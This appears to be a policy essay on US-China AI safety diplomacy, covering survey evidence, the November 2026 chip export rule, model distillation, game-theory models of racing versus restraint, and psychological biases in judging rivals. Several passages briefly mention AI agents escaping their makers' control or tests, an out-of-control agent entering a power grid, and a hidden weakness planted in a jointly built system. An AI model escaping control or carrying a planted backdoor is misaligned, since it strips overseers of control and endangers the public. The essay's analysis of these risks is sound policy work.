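Surveys can mislead even when the questions are the same. One example is a survey of elite Chinese students that the Jamestown Foundation published. In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 1,028 students from Peking and Tsinghua universities. Their questions closely followed American polls, and one, about whether people worried about AI in their daily lives, was a direct translation.

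| | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Worry little or not at all about AI in daily life | 49% | 72% |
| Support a pause of at least six months on large AI systems | 35% | 51% |
| Think AI might cause human extinction | 17% | 44% |

The Chinese students look more worried than Americans in the first row and less worried in the other two. The answers in the bottom row are also slightly different, because the students agreed that extinction was possible, while the Americans called it "very" or "somewhat" likely.

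More importantly, the groups were too different to compare. The American polls sampled adults in general. Around a year later, the two researchers paid students to answer through online forums at China's two most prestigious universities, and about 60 per cent of the respondents were men. A gap between the two groups could come from age, education, sex or timing as easily as from nationality.

Two American polls show how large such an effect can be. Both asked, in the same words, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70 per cent of voters agreed in a 2023 national poll, but only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. That gap of about 30 points is larger than any in the table, and nationality does not explain it. The students in Beijing may have answered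 as they did because they were students at an elite university.

Eighty per cent of the Chinese respondents thought AI would do more good than harm, and 85 per cent thought their government should regulate it. They ranked surveillance as the top risk more often than any other, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese people don't mind being watched.

### Differences inside each country

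If culture explains how a country approaches AI, people who share that culture should mostly agree about it, but Americans don't. Stanford HAI cites a Pew survey in which 73 per cent of American AI experts, but only 23 per cent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. For the economy, the figures were 69 and 21 per cent. These gaps are about as large as the 47-point gap between China and the United States in the Ipsos survey, although the questions were different.

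People within China differ too. Ge and colleagues note that people in some regions have a more individualistic view of the self than those in others. Chinese experts also disagree about the risk of losing control of AI, which worries some leading scientists much more than it worries one major state-affiliated think tank.

Cultures can differ despite variation of this kind, just as men are taller than women on average even though heights vary a great deal within each group. But the variation makes national averages a poor guide to the views of the few dozen people who negotiate about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, university degrees and professional or managerial jobs cared less about putting safety ahead of innovation than others did. Most officials in both capitals belong to that group.

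### Change over a few years

Culture changes slowly, so it cannot explain policy that changes quickly. Between 2023 and 2026, American policy went from Biden's order on safe AI to Vance's scorn for the subject and then to an incident channel with China, while American culture stayed much the same. Chinese guidance also changed quickly, as TC260 issued three versions of its framework in two years.

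Public attitudes to AI do differ. In Ipsos's 2022 survey, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents and 35 per cent of Americans thought that AI had more benefits than drawbacks. By 2026 the figures were 85 and 38 per cent. The gap barely changed despite the release of ChatGPT, a trade war and a change of president, as we would expect if culture were behind it. But slow-moving economic conditions would also produce a stable gap. Chinese people over 40 have seen new technology arrive alongside a huge rise in living standards, while many Americans of the same age have seen it accompanied by factory closures.

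Attitudes are not always so stable. Stanford HAI reports that the share of Indians who felt nervous about AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. Culture might therefore partly explain why the Chinese public is more hopeful than the American public, but it can't explain why either government took up or dropped AI safety when it did.

### How each country treats other partners

If Chinese culture made officials reluctant to discuss AI safety, they should have been reluctant with every government. But China held its 2025 dialogue with Britain while official talks with Washington had largely stopped. It had also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, along with the United States and other countries, at a British summit in 2023.

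American reluctance to cooperate also extends beyond China. Trump's attack on "globalist" regulation at the APEC summit applied to all international rules, including any that America's closest allies might propose.

Xiao's claim about trust can hold up better under this test than other cultural explanations. If Chinese diplomats need trust before they cooperate, they should behave differently with different countries. But Britain is a close American ally and an odd choice for a government that talks only to countries it trusts. A stronger test would be a demanding agreement, such as one that let foreign inspectors into AI laboratories. If China accepted this from Pakistan, a longtime partner, but refused it from Britain on the same terms, Xiao's explanation would be much more convincing.

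Culture also does little to explain countries' positions on autonomous weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues report that in 2018 the United States, Russia, Britain, Israel and France opposed a proposed ban on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, but not on developing or producing them. The five opponents have different cultures, and some are enemies, but all have advanced arms industries. China's position would have let it keep developing the same weapons.

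## Where the two countries' interests conflict

A government's interest is what it stands to gain or lose from an outcome, given its position and aims. The five countries that opposed a ban on autonomous weapons in 2018 had different cultures, but they had similar interests because their arms industries were similar. Even if American and Chinese officials stopped misjudging each other's motives on AI, they would still disagree about who may buy which chips.

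### Ahead and behind

A treaty to halt AI progress could bar both countries from training a model more powerful than the best in the world today. American companies have the best models, so they would have to stop, while Chinese companies could keep working until they reached the limit, and the United States would lose its lead. The treaty could instead require each country to stop where it is now, but then China would be agreeing to stay behind. Each government could reject the version that puts it at a disadvantage, even if it understood the other government perfectly.

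American leaders say openly that they want to keep their lead in AI. Frudd reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the United States "must stay ahead". The same day, Donald Trump told journalists that "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes this, he has a strong reason to protect even a small lead and to oppose safety rules that would shrink it.

The country that is ahead in AI can have reason to refuse even joint safety research. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that some safety techniques also make a model more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both better behaved and more useful. The leading country might refuse to share such a technique if its rival would gain more from it, even though sharing it would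 make both countries safer.

### The chip rule of 16 November 2026

American law already required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. In mid-November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to close this gap. BIS (2026), as the bureau is known, said that the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The main terms, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a summary for companies, are these:

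- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power.
- They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will end up in the wrong hands. American companies that file reports are exempt.
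- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Officials decide applications for data centres case by case. Computing used only to recommend things to customers, as online shops do, is exempt.

The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Companies train leading models on many times that number. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts renting them to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

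The Chinese government objected the day after the rule came out, two days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

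Misunderstanding can't explain much of this dispute, because officials in both capitals know that the rule will leave Chinese developers with less computing power. Even if Guo is wrong about the motive and every American official involved is sincerely worried about national security, Chinese companies would lose the same chips.

Trump wants China to have worse chips than the United States, rather than no chips at all. He told Fox News that Nvidia could perhaps sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a compilation of other outlets' reports. For now, the H200 is the best chip China can buy with a licence. Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for it because China was building its own chip industry, The Straits Times reported. A country that expects its rival to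 cut off supplies has good reason to build its own chips, even if it has to use worse ones for a while.

China also restricts exports, and both governments seem willing to limit sales of technology in which their own companies are strong. At the end of November the Chinese government announced that, from 29 December, companies would need permission to export certain walking and wheeled robots, along with key parts and software. The measure could hurt Unitree, a successful Chinese robot maker that earns more than 40 per cent of its revenue abroad. The German investor report *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) adds that restrictions on some AI and biotechnology products are expected to follow.

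### Who may learn from whose models

Chip controls make distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, more attractive to Chinese developers. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for an investigation that NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one 2024 case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples for training Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation lets a team with little computing power reuse the result of one expensive query many times.

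American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of it might be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official.

The dispute is partly about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. The same official said Washington believes large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Better evidence could settle this question, but the conflict of interest would remain, because American companies don't want to help train their competitors and Chinese companies want to keep learning cheaply from the best models available.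 *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) sums up the American complaint in its title.

The American government has so far acted cautiously. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on its trade blacklist over distillation.

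### Weapons and inspections

TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*, published in August, links distillation to weapons. An American who might tolerate distillation for a cheaper Chinese shopping assistant is unlikely to tolerate it for weapons.

The US and Chinese militaries are competing to build better autonomous systems. On 30 September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Bessent said that the leaders' understanding on human involvement in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". He may be right about that narrow promise, because commanders in both countries want to control their own forces.

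*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, includes one that shows why a limit on autonomous weapons is hard to agree on. Each country does best if it speeds up while its rival accepts limits, and worst if it accepts limits while its rival secretly speeds up. The researchers designed the scenario this way, so it illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of what military leaders want.

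Monitoring compliance with even the leaders' narrow understanding would be difficult. A drone that waits for a human order can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other.

Inspectors who see enough of an AI laboratory to detect a forbidden project may also learn how to copy its permitted work. American officials who already suspect Chinese companies of copying would be especially reluctant to let Chinese inspectors in. Bucknall and colleagues note that testing whether an AI system would help with biological or nuclear weapons also involves secrets, and that a partner could plant a hidden weakness in a jointly built system.

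Rivals can reduce these dangers, and Bucknall and colleagues concluded that research on verification methods may itself be a good subject for them to work on together. The United States and the Soviet Union did similar work in their Joint Verification Experiment, which helped them make progress on nuclear arms control.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about verifying compliance with a ban on superintelligence. They expect that a government project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. This seems less likely in 2026, when the companies that build the most powerful models also sell them to the public. Inspectors might struggle to distinguish a banned project from work on a commercial product.

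### What leaders could lose at home

Trump would take a political risk if he accepted a limit that seemed to help China. The paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell saying that "we want to win against China". Democrats are also signalling that they will press for strict chip controls when the new Congress meets in January, according to an analyst in the Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

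Money is also at stake. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" AI regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

The November chip rule partly reflects a quarrel inside the Trump administration. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained the week before that Commerce was slow to restrict exports of some Nvidia chips. Chen Hong of East China Normal University said in the Global Times article *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* that domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" were driving American policy. A Chinese state newspaper has an obvious reason to print this claim, but Bessent's complaints support it.

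Outsiders know less about arguments inside the Chinese government. Kulacki (2025) writes in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* that the Communist Party sees AI as one of many tools for governing, and that top officials worry about its social and political effects. This gives the Party a reason to regulate AI at home but not to accept foreign limits, especially since Chinese AI companies need to grow and earn revenue. The Commerce Ministry described the chip rule as a matter of "sovereignty, security and development interests". After his government used such language, Xi would find it hard to sign an agreement that kept China behind.

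Xi also has reasons to avoid conflict with the US. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls", and that Trump was Xi's best option. Friendly talks about AI could help prevent further controls even if Xi expected them to achieve little on safety.

### How much more can the relationship bear?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of September's Washington summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reports. He points out that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If China were ten years behind, the United States could slow down and still lead, and Chinese officials might have less to lose from a joint limit. With a gap of months, each side has more reason to keep going.

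The usual reply is that some dangers cross borders whichever country leads in AI. In a China Daily op-ed summarised by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, Daniel Castro gives the examples of automated cyberattacks and AI that helps someone design a biological threat. He argues that the two countries could share incident reports, do joint research and test models together without having the same laws.

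A shared danger does not by itself make governments willing to defend against it together, though Castro is right that a dangerous virus would also spread to the country with the best AI. McGuire accepts that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, and the September results that he called close to the maximum included the incident channel. He and Castro would probably disagree more about joint testing of models, which requires more openness than warning each other about an incident.

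### When a better belief helps, and when it doesn't

A simple model shows how beliefs and interests interact. Each government chooses between *restraint* (accepting limits for the sake of safety) and *racing* (developing AI as fast as possible). The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for the government making the choice.

| | The other government restrains | The other government races |
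|---|---|---|
| This government restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This government races | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome for each government is for both to slow down. A government that races alone gains an advantage but runs a higher risk of disaster, so its payoff is 3, lower than if both slowed down. The worst outcome for a government is to slow down alone. Game theorists call this an *assurance game* because each side is willing to slow down if it is confident enough that the other will too.

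How sure does it need to be? Let *p* be the chance that the other government restrains. The average scores are:

- restraint: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be greater than 2/3.

Now suppose the true chance that the other government will show restraint is 0.75. Restraint is worth 3 on average and racing 2.75, so restraint is the better choice. But if officials believe the chance is only 0.5, they will think restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5. They will race by mistake, and correcting their belief would change their decision. If the other government makes the same mistake, both will race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by showing restraint.

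If a lone winner gets a huge economic or military advantage, racing against a government that restrains might score 5 instead of 3. The average score for racing is then 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + 3*p*, which would require *p* to be greater than 2, and no probability can be greater than 1. Even a government that was certain of the other's restraint would race, because 5 is better than 4.

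This second game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both governments race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they could get if both showed restraint. No belief about the other side makes restraint worthwhile, so P4, the premise that correcting the error would make more cooperation possible, is false here.

Some cases fall in between. If racing alone is worth 3.5, restraint is better only when *p* is greater than 0.8. Officials who learned that *p* was really 0.75, not 0.5, would have a more accurate belief but would still race.

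### Is superintelligence worth 3 or 5?

Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" implies a large reward for racing alone, as in the second game. Katzke and Futerman think the reward is smaller than it looks. They start from the racers' assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. That rival would then have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. The system might also escape its makers' control. If the makers kept control, they would have enough power to threaten democracy in their own country.

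Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to, as in an assurance game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the four outcomes in the same order as the first table. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that AI itself might win the race.

The argument is strongest if AI brings a sudden, decisive leap in power. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI brought gradual benefits, as the Industrial Revolution did, a rival could probably keep up and no country would win outright. An official who expects gradual gains could agree with everything they say about superintelligence and still want to stay eight months ahead.

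People who disagree about how much racing is worth are disagreeing about the technology. An American official could lower that value from 5 to 3 after reading about AI agents that escaped from tests, without learning anything new about China. Inspections could also lower the reward for racing. If inspectors were likely to catch a country racing before it gained much, the second game might turn into the first, and beliefs about the other side would matter again.

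### Sorting the issues

| Issue | Closest game | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI accidents | assurance | silence about an accident can look like an attack |
| Preventing biological misuse | assurance | an epidemic would harm both countries, and careless release brings little advantage |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | prisoner's dilemma | secret cheating could bring a military advantage |
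| Limits on how capable models may become | prisoner's dilemma, if a lone racer would gain a lot | the leader fears losing its lead and the follower fears staying behind |
| Chip sales and distillation | neither | much of what one side gains, the other loses |

The classification is a judgement. *GT-HarmBench* makes a similar one, matching capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, another name for the assurance game.

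If an American company lost control of an AI agent and it entered a Chinese power grid, the American government would want Beijing to know quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be likely to trigger a warning. Deciding how much to reveal is harder. A government might want a full technical account of the other's accidents while giving only brief accounts of its own, which would make detailed accident reporting more like the second game.

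Biological misuse fits the first game for a different reason. If American models refuse to help build a biological weapon but a Chinese model does help, a terrorist can use the Chinese one. American safeguards are then worth much less, just as restraint scores badly in the table when the other side races. A developer that skips the safeguards saves some time and money, but not enough to make up for an epidemic.

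Some safety measures are worth sharing even with a rival that might give nothing back. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. An accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A method for stopping AI systems from copying themselves might also be worth sharing, provided it didn't help build better models.

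Capability limits are the most disputed of these conflicts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. This is possible if both governments come to think that a country racing alone would probably destroy itself. Neither Trump's nor Bessent's statements in November suggest that either man thinks this.

### What the model leaves out

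The two governments are in different positions, so their payoffs from racing and restraint may differ. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 to the United States and 3 to China, and the United States will race whatever it believes about China's intentions. If Chinese officials understand this, they will race too, because China would get 0 by holding back alone. A more accurate view of American interests would then make China less willing to restrain itself.

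The two countries may not be racing towards the same thing. Kulacki describes a Chinese expert who said that artificial general intelligence was not driving Party policy, and that Chinese companies focused more on robots and other products with immediate uses. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If so, China might lose less from a limit on superintelligence than the table suggests, but would lose more from a limit on factory robots.

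In the model, each government is also a single player that chooses once. But Bessent and the Commerce Department disagreed over chips, and companies make many of the decisions about how fast to develop AI. Governments meet repeatedly and can punish each other. Trump and Xi had another meeting due in December, and parts of their trade truce expire on 10 January 2027. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two players who expect to keep meeting may cooperate, because cheating today could lose them the other's cooperation later. This works only if each can see what the other has done and neither expects one victory to end the contest permanently.

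## How mistaken beliefs about a rival arise and last

An American official might put the chance of Chinese restraint at 50 per cent when it is 75 per cent. In an assurance game, that error alone could start a race. How could a well-informed official make this mistake, and why would nobody correct it?

Psychologists and political scientists have studied several biases that lead people to misjudge rivals. Most of their experiments dealt with war, peace plans or the climate, and most participants were students or members of the public. The experiments show which mistakes are common, but not how often officials make them about AI.

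### Character and circumstance

People tend to attribute other people's actions to character and their own to circumstances. For example, we might think a driver who cuts in front of us is selfish, but excuse ourselves for doing the same because we are late for the hospital. The psychologist Lee Ross called the tendency to explain others' actions by their character the "fundamental attribution error", as the Quincy Institute's *The Geopolitics of Empathy* recounts.

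The political scientist Robert Jervis described in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) how officials tend to assume that the results of another government's decisions were planned. They see only those results, whereas they know about the deadlines and departmental quarrels behind their own decisions.

In 2016, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran survey experiments for *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), giving Chinese and American respondents scenarios about a conflict in the South China Sea or around Hawaii. Respondents in both countries thought that their own side was defending itself and that the other side was on the offensive. Chinese respondents viewed American intentions much more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese intentions.

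That difference is surprising, because earlier research on culture might lead us to expect Chinese observers to be more charitable. Abbe (2026) reports in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review of the psychology for the US Army War College, that Americans are quick to explain behaviour by character, while East Asians consider a wider range of causes. Hostility between the two countries seems to have mattered more than any general style of thinking.

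In AI, for example, the American testing centre CAISI has reportedly paused publishing its evaluations. An American official would probably see this as a temporary bureaucratic matter, but a Chinese official who notices only that the reports have stopped might conclude that Washington has lost interest in safety. Similarly, an American may blame carelessness for the lack of published Chinese safety tests, while a Chinese engineer might blame a small team and a rushed release. The American may be right, but can't know that without finding out about the team and the deadline.

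### Mirror images

In 1961, Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist who spoke conversational Russian, published an account of Soviet views of America based on a visit to the Soviet Union. He found that Soviet and American views of each other were strangely similar, with each side seeing the other's actions as hostile. He called this a *mirror image* and warned that it could become self-fulfilling. He relied on his observations as a traveller, which are less reliable than a survey.

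The US Army later taught its personnel to look for mirror images. Until 2020, Abbe writes, a course at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas asked them to compare how we see ourselves, how we see them, how they see us and how they see themselves. Public statements about AI from the two countries would fill in the answers roughly like this:

| | The United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| In American eyes | inventive, and careful enough without heavy regulation | puts no limits on its developers and copies American models |
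| In Chinese eyes | uses safety as an excuse to hold others back | regulates AI responsibly and wants every country to have a say |

Each country judges itself favorably and its rival unfavorably, as in the mirror image Bronfenbrenner described. But the two countries' accusations could both be true, so the mirror image is only a reason to check each accusation against what the accused country has done.

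### What Americans and Chinese people think others think

When we have to guess a stranger's opinion, we often start from our own and adjust it too little. Psychologists call this *projection*. The best evidence of it in the United States and China comes from surveys about climate change by the political scientists Mildenberger and Tingley. They asked for second-order beliefs in six surveys:

| Respondents | Date | Number | Whose views they estimated |
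|---|---|---|---|
| American public | March 2014 | 1,815 | Americans' |
| American online workers | May 2014 | 1,131 | Americans' or Chinese people's |
| Chinese public | February 2015 | 1,659 | Chinese people's and Americans' |
| American public | March 2015 | 2,073 | both, on whether each country would keep the 2014 climate deal |
| International relations scholars | March 2015 | 1,054 | Americans', on the same deal |
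| US congressional staff | August 2016 | 106 | Americans' |

In the surveys that covered both countries' opinions, respondents said whether they agreed that global warming was happening, that people were causing it, that their country should make carbon pollution more expensive, and that it should sign a treaty to cut emissions by 90 per cent by 2050. They then guessed what percentage of Americans or Chinese people would agree with each statement.

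In both countries, people commonly projected their own views onto their compatriots. Those who disagreed with a statement gave lower estimates of how many compatriots agreed with it than those who agreed did. Even congressional staff, whose job includes understanding voters, projected their views when they estimated support for regulating carbon pollution.

Most people also guessed too low, whatever their own opinion. Americans underestimated how many Chinese people accepted climate science and supported action, and Chinese respondents made the same mistake about Americans. In the Chinese survey, 98 per cent said that global warming was happening. Americans thought that the Chinese public accepted climate science less than the American public did, when it actually accepted it more. These American guesses came from the online workers, who did not represent the country. Mildenberger and Tingley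 had deliberately invited as many doubters of global warming as believers.

The 2014 climate deal gives an idea of how large such errors can be. The United States voluntarily pledged to cut its carbon pollution by 26 per cent by 2025, and China to stabilise its own by 2030. In the March 2015 survey, 64 per cent of Americans expected their country to meet its goals. Those who expected this guessed that the share was 59 per cent, 5 points too low, while those who did not guessed 40 per cent, 24 points too low.

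Only 47 per cent of Americans expected China to meet its goals. The scholars were more pessimistic about both countries; 48 per cent expected the United States to comply and 37 per cent expected China to. These figures are forecasts, so they don't show that anyone misjudged China, but even these specialists trusted China's promise less than their own country's.

The surveys suggest that an American official might underestimate Chinese concern about AI simply because people tend to underestimate how many others share a concern. Respondents underestimated their compatriots' concern too, so rivalry can't be the whole explanation. On climate policy, respondents in each country even gave higher estimates of support in the other country than people there did.

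But these were guesses about public opinion, and a government may be more or less worried than its public. Mildenberger and Tingley surveyed no Chinese officials or scholars and had no data on the people who negotiate international agreements. The congressional staff estimated only American opinion. We therefore can't tell from these surveys whether US Treasury officials underestimate the concerns of their Chinese counterparts.

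People can also misjudge a rival by projecting too little of their own views onto it. In a 2012 study that Abbe describes, Ames and colleagues asked American adults about military activity in the South China Sea. The Americans preferred de-escalation but generally thought that Chinese citizens wanted to escalate. Those who felt similar to Chinese people were more likely to assume that Chinese citizens also wanted de-escalation. Those who felt different relied more on a stereotype of Chinese people as competitive and eager to dominate.

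Stereotypes may mislead officials more than projection does. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer et al., 2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the public. The elites overestimated how isolationist the public was, mainly because they relied on stereotypes rather than projecting their own views.

Projection and stereotyping could lead to opposite mistakes about AI. An American researcher who is deeply worried about runaway AI may assume that Xi Jinping is too, and overestimate China's interest in AI safety. A trade official who thinks China will sacrifice anything for growth may underestimate that interest.

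### The same plan from a different author

People also think less of a proposal because the other side made it, a tendency called *reactive devaluation*. Maoz and colleagues (2002) showed Jewish Israelis a peace plan that the Israeli government had written. The participants liked it less when the researchers told them it was a Palestinian plan.

Governments usually make decisions in groups, but groups don't necessarily catch their members' mistakes. In three large experiments, Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, found that groups were just as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation and two other biases that make people more hawkish. It made little difference whether the groups had a hierarchy or how diverse their members were.

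The third version of China's governance framework recommends that developers check a model's safety during training, not only before its release. If the British government recommended the same thing, American officials might well discuss whether it was practical, but because the recommendation is China's, they might begin by asking what China hoped to gain.

Suspicion of a rival's proposal is sometimes sensible. When Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, he also proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, so Chinese readers had good reason to look for a catch. Reactive devaluation is a mistake when someone rejects a rival's terms but would have accepted them from someone else, even though the consequences would be the same.

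### Does it help to imagine the rival's view?

Asking people to see a dispute from the other side, an obvious remedy for mistaken beliefs, had opposite effects on American and Chinese respondents in a study by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek. Americans who first considered how China perceived the situation became more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own. Chinese respondents who first considered the American perception became less willing to do so and more inclined to escalate. According to Abbe, they saw the American step as a sign of weakness.

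Imagining a rival's thoughts can deepen mistrust, because someone who already believes that the rival wants to dominate them will imagine plans for domination. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek concluded that scholars had exaggerated the calming effect of empathy, which can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat. A Chinese official wondering why Washington wants an incident channel might decide that Americans are frightened by their own escaped AI agents. If he decides instead that they are frightened of Chinese progress, he may hold out for access to better chips.

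The result for American respondents may be out of date. Abbe notes that Americans became more hostile to China after 2016, and that the share who called it an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024. She guesses that Americans might now react more like the Chinese respondents did. The respondents were also members of the public rather than elites, but this matters less than it may seem to, because Kertzer reviewed 162 pairs of experiments on the two groups in 2022 and found that political scientists had overstated the differences.

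Other studies are more encouraging. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* argues that considering an issue from other countries' perspectives increases support for international agreements, although loyalty to a political party weakens the effect. In a simulated arms race that Abbe describes, pairs of Canadians reached more peaceful outcomes when each tried to understand the other's point of view. In a game played in Zhejiang province, taking a partner's perspective made students send the partner more money when conditions were cooperative and less when they were competitive, so perspective-taking seems to strengthen whatever relationship already exists.

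It is hard to judge accurately why other people see something as dangerous. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) ran an experiment with 839 people in the United States. Half rated their own reasons for thinking that climate change or illegal immigration was dangerous, using nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury and loss of money. The others guessed how people who were worried about the issue would answer. Participants who shared the worry guessed fairly well, but those who didn't share it did no better than chance. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not significantly help.

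If this also applies to AI, a Chinese official who isn't afraid of losing control of AI will have trouble working out why an American is, and may conclude that the real motive is profit or containment. An American who has never worried about social unrest may be equally bad at guessing why Chinese regulators care so much about what chatbots say.

### Why nobody corrects the mistake

Few Americans speak Chinese and few Chinese people speak English, though English is becoming more common among Chinese students, according to Abbe. Travel between the two countries has also declined since the Covid-19 pandemic. Most officials therefore depend on what others choose to translate or report. An American official who relied on existing translations would have missed some of the Chinese statements that Wasil and Durgin collected, and could honestly report finding little sign of Chinese concern about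 AI safety.

State control of information is an additional barrier for Chinese readers. In 2015 the Carnegie Endowment warned that government-controlled education and propaganda might limit efforts to change Chinese beliefs about the United States, though it thought reassurance could still reach officials. Readers of Global Times learned a good deal about the chip controls in Amodei's essay, but they would need other sources to find out about American nuclear-risk testing.

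Some of the best evidence of each country's caution is secret, so the other country can't give it credit for that caution. Examples include the results of American nuclear-risk tests and Chinese companies' incident reports to the state. If a Chinese laboratory quietly abandoned a dangerous training run, that would be excellent evidence of concern, but American officials might never hear about it.

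Even an official who wants to check a rumour may not know whom to call, because neither CAISI nor the Cyberspace Administration of China has a close counterpart in the other country. Suppose CAISI's engineers come to a meeting to discuss tests for biological risks, but the Chinese internet regulators they meet want to discuss registration. Both groups could leave convinced that nobody in the other government was working on the issue they had come to discuss.

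The current dialogue avoids some of this confusion because the Treasury officials and Chinese trade negotiators conducting it already know each other. But they don't test AI models, so they have to trust someone else's account of what the other country's tests can find.

A government committee may hold on to its first opinion more firmly than one person would. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's determination than individuals did, and changed it less when they received new information. Duck of Minerva's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* claims that the security bureaucracies of both countries encourage pessimistic assumptions. This is an assertion, but it is plausible. An analyst may lose her job if she wrongly predicts that China would keep an agreement, but she loses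 little if she wrongly predicts that China would break it, because her government then doesn't sign and nobody finds out that she was wrong.

*The Damocles delusion* links feeling that one's country is powerful to perceiving more threat, using surveys of Russian elites, experiments with Americans and US Cold War documents. A growing lead in AI might therefore make US officials more suspicious of China.

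Distrust between the two countries also predates the dispute over AI. Surveys for a joint American and Chinese project found little strategic trust (Swaine, Odell and colleagues, 2013). Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to think about things that theorists expect to reduce fear, including trade ties, nuclear deterrence and how each side's defences can frighten the other. None of these easily reduced people's sense of threat.

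### The rival as an argument at home

Some beliefs last because they are useful. An American who opposes AI regulation can turn a debate about what companies should test into one about national survival by saying that China will not slow down. In China, a ministry or company can claim that "safety" means containing China, and so treat an awkward question about biological risks as foreign pressure.

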